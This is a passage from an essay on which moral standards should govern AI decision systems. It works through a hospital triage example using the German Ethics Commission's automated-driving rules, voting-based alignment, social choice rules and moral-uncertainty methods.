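However, the norms for humans make allowances for human limits. Imagine a doctor alone at night with two dying patients and time to read only one file. Hardly anyone will criticise her for treating the patient whose file she has read. An AI system can read both files in a second, so it doesn't need this allowance. But if its designers trained it on choices that hospitals had accepted from doctors, it could easily learn to decide as if it had the same limits, for example by favouring whichever patient arrived first.

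Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister to write guidelines for self-driving cars, raised a similar problem about drivers. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. Courts judge such cases afterwards and take the special circumstances into account, and the Commission thought that programmers could not readily turn these judgments into general rules written in advance.

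The distinction between unlawful and culpable also suggests a reply. The designers could copy the norm without the excuse by asking what a doctor should do if she had both files, a reliable prognosis and time to think. This changes nothing in the case of A and B, because the doctor already knows that A would gain 10 years and B would gain 12.

The reply works less well when a human limit changes what the person ought to do. A doctor with thirty seconds to decide should go by rough signs, and doing so needs no excuse. To remove that limit, an AI's designers have to imagine a doctor with abilities no real doctor has. The more they idealise her, the less they can learn from the guidelines and court cases that made the standard attractive.

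### The standard for machines

The AI-actor standard would give people the coin toss they want from a machine in this case. It also leaves room for any morally relevant differences between humans and machines. But it is unclear what the standard requires. Chen and Xie suggest that machines might face stronger utilitarian demands because they are better at optimising, or might be exempt from moral constraints that presuppose dignity, autonomy or intention. Both suggestions would tend to make an AI favour total benefit and treat B, whereas the people in Kneer and Viehoff's experiments more often wanted fairness from an AI. Designers who adopt this standard could therefore find that theory and survey results conflict.

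People's expectations of machines may also be unstable. Chen and Xie asked participants how much "purity", which concerns disgust and the avoidance of contamination, matters in judging humans and in judging AI. On average, every group thought it mattered more for AI, but the gap was 1.85 points among people who had just read about a repairman and 1.33 among those who had read about a robot. This result was exploratory, and purity has little to do with A and B. Still, reading one short story seems to have changed what people thought was important in judging AI.

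Chen and Xie raise the possibility that people judge humans and machines differently only while they can't see the human choices behind the machine. They warn that behaviour which meets the AI-actor standard may seem inappropriate once people discover that somebody programmed it deliberately. For example, B's family might accept that a computer tossed a coin, but they might feel differently if they learned that a committee had decided months earlier that B's two extra years would not count.

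The hospital could respond by using only informed expectations. It could tell people how accurate the system's prognoses are, who built it, and what happens to patients like A and B under each rule, and then ask what the system should do. If most people still wanted the coin, their preference would be much harder to dismiss. What people expect of doctors can change too, which is a reason to ask again from time to time, not to ignore the answers. But people who know all this are no longer thinking about the machine alone, so their view of what the AI should do may end up close to their view of what its designers should do.

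### The standard for designers

People's stricter judgments of the engineers in the mine-train experiment could have different implications for A and B, depending on the reason for them. If people were stricter because they dislike turning a tragic choice into a standing rule, they will probably also dislike a rule under which patients like A always lose, and the designer standard will favour the coin. If they were stricter because they thought of the engineers as killing the miner, the result may not apply to A and B, because treating B isn't killing A. The designer standard could then agree with the human-actor standard and favour B.

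The case for this standard is that designers make a deliberate policy for thousands of patients, so norms for a single choice at a bedside are a poor guide. The standard also applies to people who can answer for their decisions. The Ethics Commission observed that automated driving shifts accountability from the motorist to manufacturers and operators, and to the bodies that make infrastructure, policy and legal decisions. It would be odd to hold engineers accountable for a crash but judge their work by a standard meant for a driver with half a second to react.

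But many systems learn their behaviour from data. Suppose the hospital trains its system on 50,000 past cases, and it turns out to treat B. No engineer wrote a rule for this, and perhaps none of them thought about patients like A and B, so a norm about how to program the choice does not seem to apply.

The designers still chose the training data, decided what to reward, and released the system. Before release, they could give it 1,000 test pairs like A and B. If it picked the type-B patient in 970 of them, releasing it unchanged would be about as deliberate as writing the rule. The Commission suggested something similar for cars that learn. A neutral body would keep a central catalogue of relevant driving scenarios, which it could use to develop common standards and acceptance tests.

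Testing before release is less useful for a system that keeps learning afterwards. *Acceptable Misalignment* discusses robots whose designers fix only general heuristics, not the goals the robots will set themselves or the skills they will acquire. The designer standard for such a system has to cover monitoring and withdrawing it, as well as the choice between B and the coin. An engineer who could not have foreseen a change in the system's behaviour may still be at fault for not checking for one.

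Some object to designers deciding at all. The Commission imagined a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff and save them. In a highly automated car, the programmer or the software makes that choice, and even if it is the right one, somebody else has decided that the driver will die. The Commission thought this threatened people's moral self-determination. The Technical University of Munich interviewed one of its members, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, under the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

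This worry is serious in the driver's case, because he loses a choice about his own life. It is weaker in the hospital, where someone other than A and B would make the decision even without a machine.

### Leaving the decision to a doctor

If the system only estimates how long each patient would live, a doctor chooses between A and B and can answer for the choice. The doctor may also notice something missing from the data, for example that B doesn't want the treatment.

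This option doesn't avoid the question of standards altogether, because the designers have to decide what advice to show the doctor, and that advice can steer her decision. She may simply follow the ranking if the screen puts B first, but she is more likely to consider tossing a coin if it describes two patients with similar prospects.

A bigger problem is that a doctor's approval can become a formality. In an eight-hour shift, a doctor who reviews 40 pairs has 12 minutes for each, which may be enough to read both files. With 480 pairs, she has one minute for each and will probably approve whatever the system recommends. She is then responsible for the decision even though she did little to make it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes the related point that even a system with a perfectly specified objective can fail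 to be aligned if people cannot effectively monitor or verify what it does.

In a crash there is no time for review. Although the Commission strongly valued human self-determination, it wanted manufacturers to design highly automated cars that would almost never need to hand control abruptly to the driver. In an emergency, the car should reach a safe condition without human help.

Germany's law on autonomous driving divides the work in a similar way, leaving the decision to a human when there is time. The government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), provides for a human "technical supervisor" who can switch off the car's autonomous function and approve manoeuvres from a distance. The supervisor need not watch the car all the time and may look after several cars at once. If the car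 could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example because a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, it must put itself into a safe state, suggest what to do and send the supervisor the data needed to decide. But the car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor orders it.

The hospital could also reserve the doctor's time for the pairs that need it. Suppose that in 440 of the 480 pairs, one patient would gain nothing from the treatment. The system could decide these and send the other 40 to the doctor, who would again have 12 minutes for each. To check that she was really reviewing the recommendations, the hospital could occasionally insert ones with obvious mistakes. If she approved most of these, the system would in effect be deciding, and the hospital would need one of the other three standards.

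### The German Commission's answer

The Commission's fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, and a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court chaired it. Most of its rules on crashes concern what people may program in advance, so it mainly used the designer standard. It did not just ask what a good driver would do, and it did not look for duties specific to cars.

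One of the Commission's rules is that cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The Commission recognized that this could go wrong, since damaging a tanker might cause an oil spill and a crash might bring down a city's power grid. It adopted the rule anyway because it preferred a plausible and feasible rule that prevents the most harm in most cases to a perfect rule that nobody can yet implement.

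The Commission was much less willing to standardise choices between human lives. It held that these choices depend on the actual situation, including how unpredictably the people involved behave, and that nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. This is probably true, but a car whose programmers write no rule for such cases will still do something, and it may just brake in its lane and hit whoever is in front of it. The Commission could reply that such a car at least doesn't single anyone out, which is also part of the appeal of a coin toss.

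When an accident is unavoidable, the Commission strictly prohibits the software from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

The Commission said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but that nobody may "offset" victims against one another. The argument for allowing the programming is that nobody knows before a crash who the victims will be. If the software lowers the risk equally for every road user, it is in the interests even of the people it later harms. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's overall risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

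However, the Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might be different when all of the people are already in danger. For example, a skidding car might be about to hit four people and be able to avoid either one of them or the other three. Choosing the course that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable in that situation. The members could not fully agree on this and recommended further study.

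A and B are both already in danger, and one of them will die whatever the hospital does, so counting lives does not favour either patient. B's longer prognosis presumably reflects age or physical constitution, factors the Commission would not let a car consider. If its rules applied to hospitals, the system could not favour B for the two extra years, and a coin toss would be an obvious way to choose. But the Commission was writing about roads, and hospitals could not adopt the ban without changes because they have to consider a patient's physical condition to find out whether a treatment will work.

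The equal-risk condition may transfer better. A coin toss meets it, but a rule of always treating the patient with more years to gain does not, at least for people who already know they would be type A.

German law then adopted only part of this. Under the act that came into force in July 2021, an autonomous car's accident-avoidance system must meet three requirements, which are already in the Deutscher Bundestag's bill:

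- It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give them different weights based on personal characteristics.

These provisions of the act omit the Commission's ban on offsetting victims and include no explicit duty to save the larger number. A car that must hit either one person or three may not consider their ages, but the provisions don't specify whether it may consider how many people it would hit. The requirement to reduce harm seems to favour considering the number. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* calls the result "(non-)regulation" and questions whether the act should be a model for other countries.

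The legislators kept the parts of the Commission's answer that were easiest to agree on but gave manufacturers no clear guidance on the hardest part. A hospital law with the same wording would probably cause an immediate dispute over whether a patient's life expectancy is a personal characteristic.

### When no choice is needed

The standards often agree. If the treatment would give B 40 years and A an extra week, it should go to B whether a doctor or an AI decides. If both would gain exactly 10 years, fairness supports tossing a coin, and total benefit gives no reason against it. A second dose would remove the conflict, so a hospital that can borrow one from a neighbouring hospital should do so before choosing between the standards. The Ethics Commission also put prevention first, and wanted manufacturers to use better brakes, sensors, warning signals and roads so that dilemmas would not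 arise.

People's answers can also differ without changing what a designer should do. In the mine-train experiment, majorities wanted the train diverted whether they were judging the repairman, the robot or the engineers, so a designer who followed the majority would build the same robot under all three standards. A designer who required two-thirds support would build a different robot under the engineers' standard, because support for diverting the train fell just short of two-thirds there.

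The hospital could estimate how often the standards conflict by working out what each implies for 1,000 past pairs. If they conflicted in only 100, as they do for A and B, the choice of standard would affect one pair in ten. The hospital could then use the system straight away for pairs where the standards agree and have doctors decide the rest while the argument continued.

### How much mismatch is tolerable?

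When the standards conflict, any system will violate at least one. If the hospital's system treats B, it will go against people who want a machine to toss a coin. If it tosses the coin, it won't do what those same people think a doctor should do. LaCroix thinks the useful question about any system is whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices.

*Acceptable Misalignment* argues that perfect alignment is impossible, and that the remaining risk of harm is acceptable only if it is limited, it is justified, and people can revise their assessment of it. To decide whether a risk is limited, we should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms could add up. To decide whether it is justified, we should ask who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection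 or redress.

If treating type B is right and the hospital tosses coins for the 100 disputed pairs, it loses 100 life-years on average. If tossing coins is right and the hospital always treats type B, it loses no life-years, but about 50 type-A patients who would have survived die, and about 50 type-B patients live in their place. In both cases 100 people die, so neither mistake is clearly more limited than the other. They differ more in who dies, since all the deaths under the fixed rule are type-A patients, while the coin divides the deaths about equally between the two groups. The coin is therefore somewhat easier to justify to the people who lose, at least while the difference in years is small.

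It isn't enough for most people to accept the rule. *Acceptable Misalignment* draws on Behnam Taebi's distinction between a technology's social acceptance and its ethical acceptability. A majority may accept a risk because the people affected lack information or have no realistic alternative. Type-A patients could easily be a small minority in the hospital's survey. LaCroix likewise points out that a system can be almost perfectly accurate in its performance and completely transparent but still be misaligned because it serves one group's goals at the expense of others.

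Using this idea here is risky because *Acceptable Misalignment* is mainly about what designers of learning robots cannot foresee, whereas the hospital knows exactly which patients its rule will disadvantage. Calling a deliberate wrong a "residual risk" doesn't make it acceptable. If the hospital has good reason to think A is entitled to a chance, it should give A one. Tolerating misalignment makes more sense when informed people still disagree about the right answer and the hospital has to act anyway.

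The ability to revise the decision matters most in that situation. The hospital could start with one ward, publish how many type-A and type-B patients received treatment, and set a date to reconsider the rule. This would not help patients who had already died, but it would stop the hospital from repeating a mistake made in the first 100 pairs in the next 10,000.

The best option probably depends on how much time there is. When a doctor has time to read both files, leaving close cases like A and B to her preserves responsibility with little downside. When she doesn't, the designer standard seems the best starting point, because the hospital is deliberately choosing a policy. The other two standards are still useful as checks. If a proposed rule would be wrong for a well-informed doctor to follow, or informed patients would object to a machine following it, the designers should have to explain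 why they want it.

| Option | What happens to A and B if the survey tendencies hold | Main strength | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-actor standard | The system treats B | Familiar, with a long record of guidelines and cases | When it copies allowances for pressure or limited knowledge that a machine doesn't need |
| AI-actor standard | The system tosses a coin | Matches what people want from a machine | When expectations are misinformed or change with how the question describes the machine |
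| Designer standard | Unclear, but a coin if people object to standing rules | Treats programming as deliberate policy and addresses people who can answer for it | When the system learns behaviour that its designers could not foresee or test |
| Human decision | The doctor probably treats B | Keeps a responsible person in charge | When speed or the number of cases turns review into a formality |

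## Who should settle the standard when people disagree?

Designers can agree to treat programming as a deliberate policy and still disagree about A and B. One may think the system should treat B and another that it should toss a coin, and neither need have made an obvious mistake. The hospital still has to choose, and those who disagree with its choice will want to know why they should accept it.

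Schuster and Kilov think today's leading alignment methods give people no good reason to accept a model's answer when it is controversial. Such a reason could be epistemic, meaning that the method is likely to find the right answer, or political, meaning that the method has the authority to decide even when it gets the answer wrong. People accept a blood test for the first kind of reason and an election result for the second.

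The way developers have gathered human input gives some support to this view. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork among the usual sources of raters. Nobody elects these workers or picks them for their moral insight. The paper also quotes the researchers who introduced constitutional AI, who said they chose its principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way". If a model trained by either method recommended treating B, A's family would have little reason to defer to it.

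### Putting it to a vote

One way to settle the standard is to ask many people. The Moral Machine website shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups it should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these answers, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that makes such choices itself. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that the data was originally meant only to describe people's preferences.

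The system estimates how much weight each voter gives to 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of victims, their type, and whether they were crossing legally. It then averages everyone's weights into a single model. In an emergency, the car uses the averaged weights to score each option and picks the one with the highest score. The system does the averaging in advance because a car can't consult 1.3 million separate models in a split second.

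Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaged model by comparing its choices with the results of a vote based on the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten, so the average is a good substitute for the vote. This agreement doesn't show that the vote gives the right answer. The individual models are also rough, because each voter made only about 14 comparisons. Even in a simulation with 30 per voter, the learned models picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time.

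Averaging also involves a moral choice. Suppose 60 voters score B one point ahead of A, while 40 voters, who care more about A's youth, score A two points ahead. A show of hands favours B by 60 to 40. The average difference, however, is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$$

which favours A. The system infers the size of these scores partly from how consistently each person answers, so firm opinions count for more than hesitant ones. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once the voters are averaged into one model, all the common voting rules accept the same winner. This makes the choice of rule look unimportant, but only because the averaging has already settled how much each opinion counts.

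Moral Machine voters also had no way to ask for a lottery. A hospital system that follows the average preference will treat the type-B patient in all 10,000 pairs, even if the preference for type-B patients is slight. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises this general worry in its title. The hospital could reduce the problem by letting people vote for lotteries. Conitzer and colleagues observe that the options people vote on can be probability distributions.

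Another safeguard is to limit what the public decides. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a parallel project on kidney exchange by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who asked 289 people to compare eight types of patient. Their system used the answers only to break ties between plans that matched the maximum number of patients with donors. A bad vote can then do less damage. But if the hospital counted life-years and used the vote only to break ties, it would always treat B, settling the dispute in favour of total benefit before anyone voted.

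Large votes can be good evidence on some questions. If 1,001 people each have an independent 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Conitzer and colleagues claim this advantage for questions of fact, where researchers can check how reliable people are. To check how reliable voters are about A and B, we would already need to know the right answer. A vote is therefore more promising as a political reason to adopt a standard than as evidence that the standard is right. The political reason depends on who could take part, and visitors to a website don't have the authority of an electorate.

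### Choosing the voting rule

Even a vote open to everyone needs a rule for counting. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. Applied to the hospital, with a lottery weighted by life-years as the third option, the votes could look like this:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Treat B | Even coin | Weighted lottery |
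| 4 | Treat B | Weighted lottery | Even coin |
| 9 | Even coin | Weighted lottery | Treat B |
| 4 | Weighted lottery | Treat B | Even coin |
| 2 | Weighted lottery | Even coin | Treat B |

A Borda count gives an option two points for each first-place vote and one for each second-place vote. The weighted lottery wins with 25 points, ahead of the coin with 24 and treating B with 20. An instant runoff first removes the weighted lottery, which has the fewest first-place votes, and treating B then beats the coin by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer treating B to the coin, the coin to the weighted lottery, and the weighted lottery to treating B. The method breaks this cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, the 12 to 11 vote for treating B over the coin, so the coin wins.

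So each of the three options wins under a respectable rule, even though no voter changes their mind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter is a dictator. The usual response is to drop the condition that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count, which drops this condition, places the coin ahead of treating B here, but treating B would have won if nobody had proposed the weighted lottery.

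Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, conclude that choosing a voting rule is a moral decision. The Borda count rewards options that few people strongly dislike, which suits someone who thinks the hospital should avoid provoking any large group. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard preference training for language models ranks answers in much the same way. An instant runoff gives more importance to first choices. Designers who hold a vote to avoid moral philosophy still have to decide who may vote, how to measure voters' views, and how to combine them. Baum and Slavkovik say that voting only moves the moral problem into these choices, where it is often harder to see.

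Even their own framework builds in one side's view, though this is easy to miss. One of their minimal conditions for combining moral considerations is that adding something good must raise an option's overall value. Kamm's view of the sore throat case is hard to reconcile with that condition, because she thinks curing the sore throat as well should make no difference to which patient the doctor saves. A system that met the condition and chose the option with the highest value would always save the patient whose treatment also cured the sore throat.

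Some decisions may not belong to voters. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a condition proposed by the economist Amartya Sen, that individuals should have the final say on certain matters. They suggest that, in shared systems such as medical triage, this could mean deferring to a doctor's judgment or giving a stakeholder representative a veto. In the hospital example, a veto for patients like A would block the rule that always treats type B, so whoever assigns the veto largely settles the dispute. Baum and Slavkovik still think voting can be useful, and they want designers to state their assumptions openly and let people challenge and revise them.

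### What developers have asked the public

AI developers have begun to consult the public about how their models should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2023), about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic turned the statements with wide support into a constitution, which overlapped by about half with the one its staff had written. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on the company's version and was about as good at language and mathematics.

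In *Collective Alignment*, OpenAI (2025) reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models. It compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The judgments mostly matched the document, and OpenAI changed it in some of the places where they didn't.

These exercises answer part of Schuster and Kilov's political objection, since a rule that many kinds of people support has a better claim to acceptance than one a company wrote alone. But Anthropic favoured statements supported by both main opinion groups in its data. If one group wanted the system to treat B and the other wanted a coin toss, neither statement would pass, and the model would have no instruction for the case that caused the disagreement. OpenAI's method can deal with divided opinion, but only because the company decides which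 changes to adopt, so it does little to answer the objection to companies settling moral disputes.

### Choosing without knowing your place

A vote on the hospital's rule will partly reflect self-interest, because people who expect to be type-B patients gain from a rule that favours type B. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, tried to remove this influence in five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a game, gathering wood alongside three computer-controlled players. Some players had fields full of trees and others had very few. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow. It could either increase the group's total harvest, mostly by helping in the dense fields, or give priority to the worst-off players.

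Some participants knew which field they would have, while others chose without knowing, behind a veil of ignorance. Those who did not know more often chose to prioritize the worst off, and more often mentioned fairness when explaining their choice. They were also more likely to keep that choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. Neither attitudes to risk nor politics adequately explained the difference.

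The veil of ignorance gives people on the losing side a fairly good reason to accept a rule, because those who chose it could not have designed it for their own benefit. It also removes self-interest as a source of error, but two doctors with nothing to gain could still disagree about A and B.

However, the game's design limits what the study shows about the hospital's choice. Participants had only two principles to choose from, and neither gave players equal chances. Luck alone decided who had the poor fields, so the inequality was clearly undeserved. The assistant could also divide its time between players, whereas the hospital can't divide its treatment. Giving priority to the worst off doesn't clearly favor A or B unless the hospital also considers something like their ages. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what people would choose behind a veil. Someone there who cared only about their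 own life expectancy would want the hospital to treat B. The study is therefore better evidence that the veil changes people's choices than that it would lead them to choose the coin.

### What people call a fair compromise

The options on offer matter in other experiments too. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) cite two earlier studies in which participants preferred the largest total benefit to the best result for the worst off. Their own experiment added an option between these two, a contractualist method that looks for a result everyone could agree to, and compared it with the utilitarian method of adding up everyone's benefits. They represented the contractualist method with the Nash product, which multiplies the benefits together, so a very low benefit for any group greatly lowers the product.

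In one of their scenarios, a health department chooses between proposals that would lower the cost of a medical visit for three equally large groups. One proposal saves the first group $1 and the other two $101 each. Another saves every group $51. The sums are

$$1 + 101 + 101 = 203 \qquad 51 + 51 + 51 = 153$$

and the products are

$$1 \times 101 \times 101 = 10{,}201 \qquad 51 \times 51 \times 51 = 132{,}651$$

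The utilitarian method therefore favours the first proposal and the Nash product the second. A third proposal was worse than these on both measures.

Participants chose the "best compromise" in scenarios where the two methods disagreed. When they saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers (54%) matched the Nash product and 37 (17%) matched the sum. With charts, between 67% and 76% matched the Nash product and between 11% and 18% matched the sum. In scenarios where both methods favoured the same proposal, only 42% of the answers given without charts picked it, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Many people evidently found the bare numbers hard to compare, so the results with charts are more informative.

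The word "compromise" may have encouraged participants to look for a proposal every group could accept. If Moore and colleagues had asked which proposal did the most good, more people would probably have added up the benefits. The participants were also all American adults. Still, the result counts against treating adding up benefits as the neutral default, as Moore and colleagues say most research does.

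Maximizing the Nash product would mean tossing a coin between A and B. Treating B outright gives A an expected 0 life-years and B an expected 12, for a product of zero. Tossing a coin gives them an expected 5 and 6, for a product of 30, which is higher than any weighted lottery can achieve. But the coin toss comes out ahead only if the hospital multiplies the patients' expected life-years. If it multiplies the life-years they actually get, the product is always zero, because one of them always dies. So the method leaves unresolved the old argument over whether a chance is worth anything to the person who loses.

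### Acting on several views at once

Designers could admit that they don't know which moral view is right and choose an action that takes several views into account. The best-known proposal for handling this moral uncertainty treats it like uncertainty about the weather, considering both how likely each view is to be right and how bad it would be to act wrongly if it is. Someone who thinks rain is fairly unlikely may still carry an umbrella, because getting soaked is much worse than carrying one unnecessarily.

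The proposal begins with a credence in each view, which is the probability that the view is correct. Each view also assigns every option a choiceworthiness, a number for how strong the reasons for it are. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *x* is the average of these numbers, weighted by credence:

$$EC(x) = \sum_{t} c(t)\, v_t(x)$$

Here *c(t)* is the credence in view *t*, and *v_t(x)* is the choiceworthiness of *x* according to view *t*. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest result.

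Suppose the designers have a credence of 0.6 in total benefit and 0.4 in fair chances. On the first view, treating B is better than tossing the coin by one life-year. On the second, treating B is worse, because it is unfair to A, and the unfairness is as bad as losing *u* life-years. The advantage of treating B is then

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times u$$

If *u* is 1, the advantage is 0.2 and the system should treat B. If *u* is 3, it is −0.6 and the system should toss the coin. The two options are equal when *u* is 1.5, so the system should toss the coin whenever the unfairness is worse than losing a year and a half of life. If B stood to gain 40 years and A only 10, a coin toss would lose 15 expected years, and the system should toss the coin only if the unfairness were worse than losing 22.5 years.

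The designers could instead follow whichever view they think is more likely to be true. With these credences, they would then always treat B, even if this were a terrible injustice according to the fair-chances view and only a few days were at stake according to the total-benefit view. They would also reverse their policy if their credence in total benefit fell from 0.51 to 0.49. Expected choiceworthiness avoids both problems, but it requires a value for *u*.

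It is hard to see how to value unfairness in life-years. Someone who cares about both fairness and benefit, as Broome does, can at least ask how many life-years a fair chance is worth. But someone who thinks that fairness always comes first doesn't measure unfairness in life-years. If the unfairness is as bad as losing 1,000 life-years, the system flips the coin as soon as the credence in the fair-chances view exceeds about 0.1%. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because a view that hardly anyone believes can control the decision if the stakes on that view are enormous. One response is to rescale the views so that each has the same amount at stake. In a choice between only two options, treating B then gains 0.6 and loses 0.4, so the system always treats B, just as if the designers had followed the likelier view.

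A designer who decides under moral uncertainty has an epistemic reason to accept the result because it follows from their own credences, or degrees of confidence in each moral view, but a patient with different credences doesn't share that reason. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, instead treat credences as the shares of a group that support each view. This makes the method more democratic, but it also turns it into a vote in which opinions with higher stakes count for more. Also, 60% support for total benefit would not mean that it is 60% likely to be right.

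### A moral parliament

Another approach is a moral parliament, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so total benefit would have 60 of 100 seats and fair chances 40. The delegates bargain over what to do across many decisions. Moore and colleagues describe a version by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord as based on agreement rather than the adding up used in expected choiceworthiness.

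If the parliament decided each case by majority, the total-benefit side would win every vote and nobody would need to bargain. Suppose instead that when the two sides can't agree, a lottery picks which one decides, with a 60% chance for the total-benefit side and 40% for the fair-chances side. In the case of A and B, A would then have a 20% chance of treatment, because the fair-chances side has a 40% chance of deciding and would toss a coin.

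The delegates can do better by trading. Suppose the hospital has two pairs of patients. In one pair the patients would gain 10 and 12 years, and in the other 10 and 40, so a coin toss loses an expected 1 life-year in the first pair and 15 in the second. Suppose the fair-chances delegates care equally about both pairs. If talks fail, the expected loss is 0.4 × (1 + 15) = 6.4 life-years, and the expected number of coin tosses is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The delegates could instead agree to toss a coin for the first pair and treat the patient who would gain 40 years in the second. This reduces the expected loss to 1 life-year and guarantees one coin toss, so both sides prefer it.

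The delegates only had to know which decisions mattered most to their own side, not how many life-years a fair chance is worth. But the rule for what happens when talks fail now has much of the influence that the exchange rate had before, and it needs its own justification. Other bargains, such as tossing a coin for only 90% of pairs like the first, would also have been better for both sides than no agreement. Newberry and Ord think the Nash product has many of the virtues they want in an agreement. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Moore and colleagues also cite, argue for adding up instead because they think the Nash product is too conservative.

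A parliament gives people on the losing side a modest political reason to accept the decisions that went against them, since their view won some of the others. That reason may not mean much to A, however, if the fair-chances delegates gave up A's coin toss to secure someone else's.

### When the forecasts are unreliable

Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also depend on the situation. Utilitarian reasoning relies on forecasts, so they think it should get less weight where forecasts are poor. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. The country is under blockade, and the insulin could save many diabetics if the blockade lasts, but the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict this accurately.

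The robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rule-based view. For the option of saving the insulin, Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1, because the forecast is unreliable, and leave the other unchanged. They then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

$$\frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.4} \approx 0.13 \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.06 + 0.4} \approx 0.87$$

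For the option of saving the patient, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 because the robot knows what would happen. Another calculation with a similar adjustment assumes that utilitarianism gives the insulin a value of 1 and the patient 0, while the rule-based view gives the insulin 0 and the patient 3. The robot saves the patient, but it would have done so without the adjustment. The exchange rate decides this case too, since 0.4 × 3 is already twice 0.6 × 1.

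Szabo and Modgil prove that using different credences for different options can lead a robot to choose an option that ranks lower under every moral view it considers. In a second version of the story, saving the insulin ranks above saving the patient under both of the robot's moral views. The insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 under one view, and 4 and 3 under the other. After the adjustment, the insulin gets 2.2 and the patient about 2.61, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it needn't be a fault.

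That is hard to accept, because if every view the designers take seriously favours treating B, doubts about a forecast shouldn't lead the system to toss a coin instead. A simpler way to allow for bad forecasts is to reduce the predicted benefit. If the hospital's prognoses are right only 75% of the time, following them gains half a year over a coin toss instead of a full year. A coin toss is then the better choice when the unfairness is worse than losing 0.75 life-years, down from 1.5. Poor forecasts still strengthen the case for a coin toss, but the credences stay the same and no unanimous judgment is overturned. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that designers should use their formulas to adjust credences, and leave that question to further work.

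### Whom to ask, and about which agent

Each of these procedures uses people's opinions or someone's credences, and a value fork makes it unclear which ones to use. The Moral Machine asked what a car should do, Weidinger and colleagues asked about an AI assistant, and Moore and colleagues asked about a health department run by people. If people hold humans and machines to different standards, the hospital can't simply apply the answers about the health department to its system. A panel of experienced doctors might have the same problem, since they are mostly experts in what doctors should do.

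Credences can also differ between doctors and AI systems. Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.6 in total benefit for doctors but only 0.4 for AI systems. The doctor should then toss the coin only if the unfairness is worse than losing 1.5 life-years, but the system should toss it if the unfairness is worse than losing about 0.67. If the unfairness is as bad as losing one year, the doctor should treat B and the system should toss the coin. Anyone who took the system's credences from a survey of how people judge doctors would therefore get the wrong answer for the system, according to the designer's own credences.

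The most useful question is probably what the hospital should program its system to do for all the patients it will treat, because that is the decision the hospital faces. Asking the same people about a doctor too would help separate a real difference in their standards from doubts about the system's accuracy.

It also matters who these people are. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh that polled a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff instead of the general public. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. A hospital could do the same with patients, families, donors and doctors. They would know more than visitors to a website, but also more about their own interests. If one patient in ten is type A, a simple majority of patients could vote for a rule under which the other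 nine always win.

Reserving half the seats on a panel for type-A patients would prevent this, but it would give each of them nine times the influence of a type-B patient. Asking only healthy people who don't yet know their type avoids that problem but leaves out the chronically ill. Conitzer and colleagues add that some of the people affected, such as small children, would need someone to speak for them. The hospital has to decide how much say each group gets before it can count votes, and that decision is partly about what fairness to type-A patients requires.

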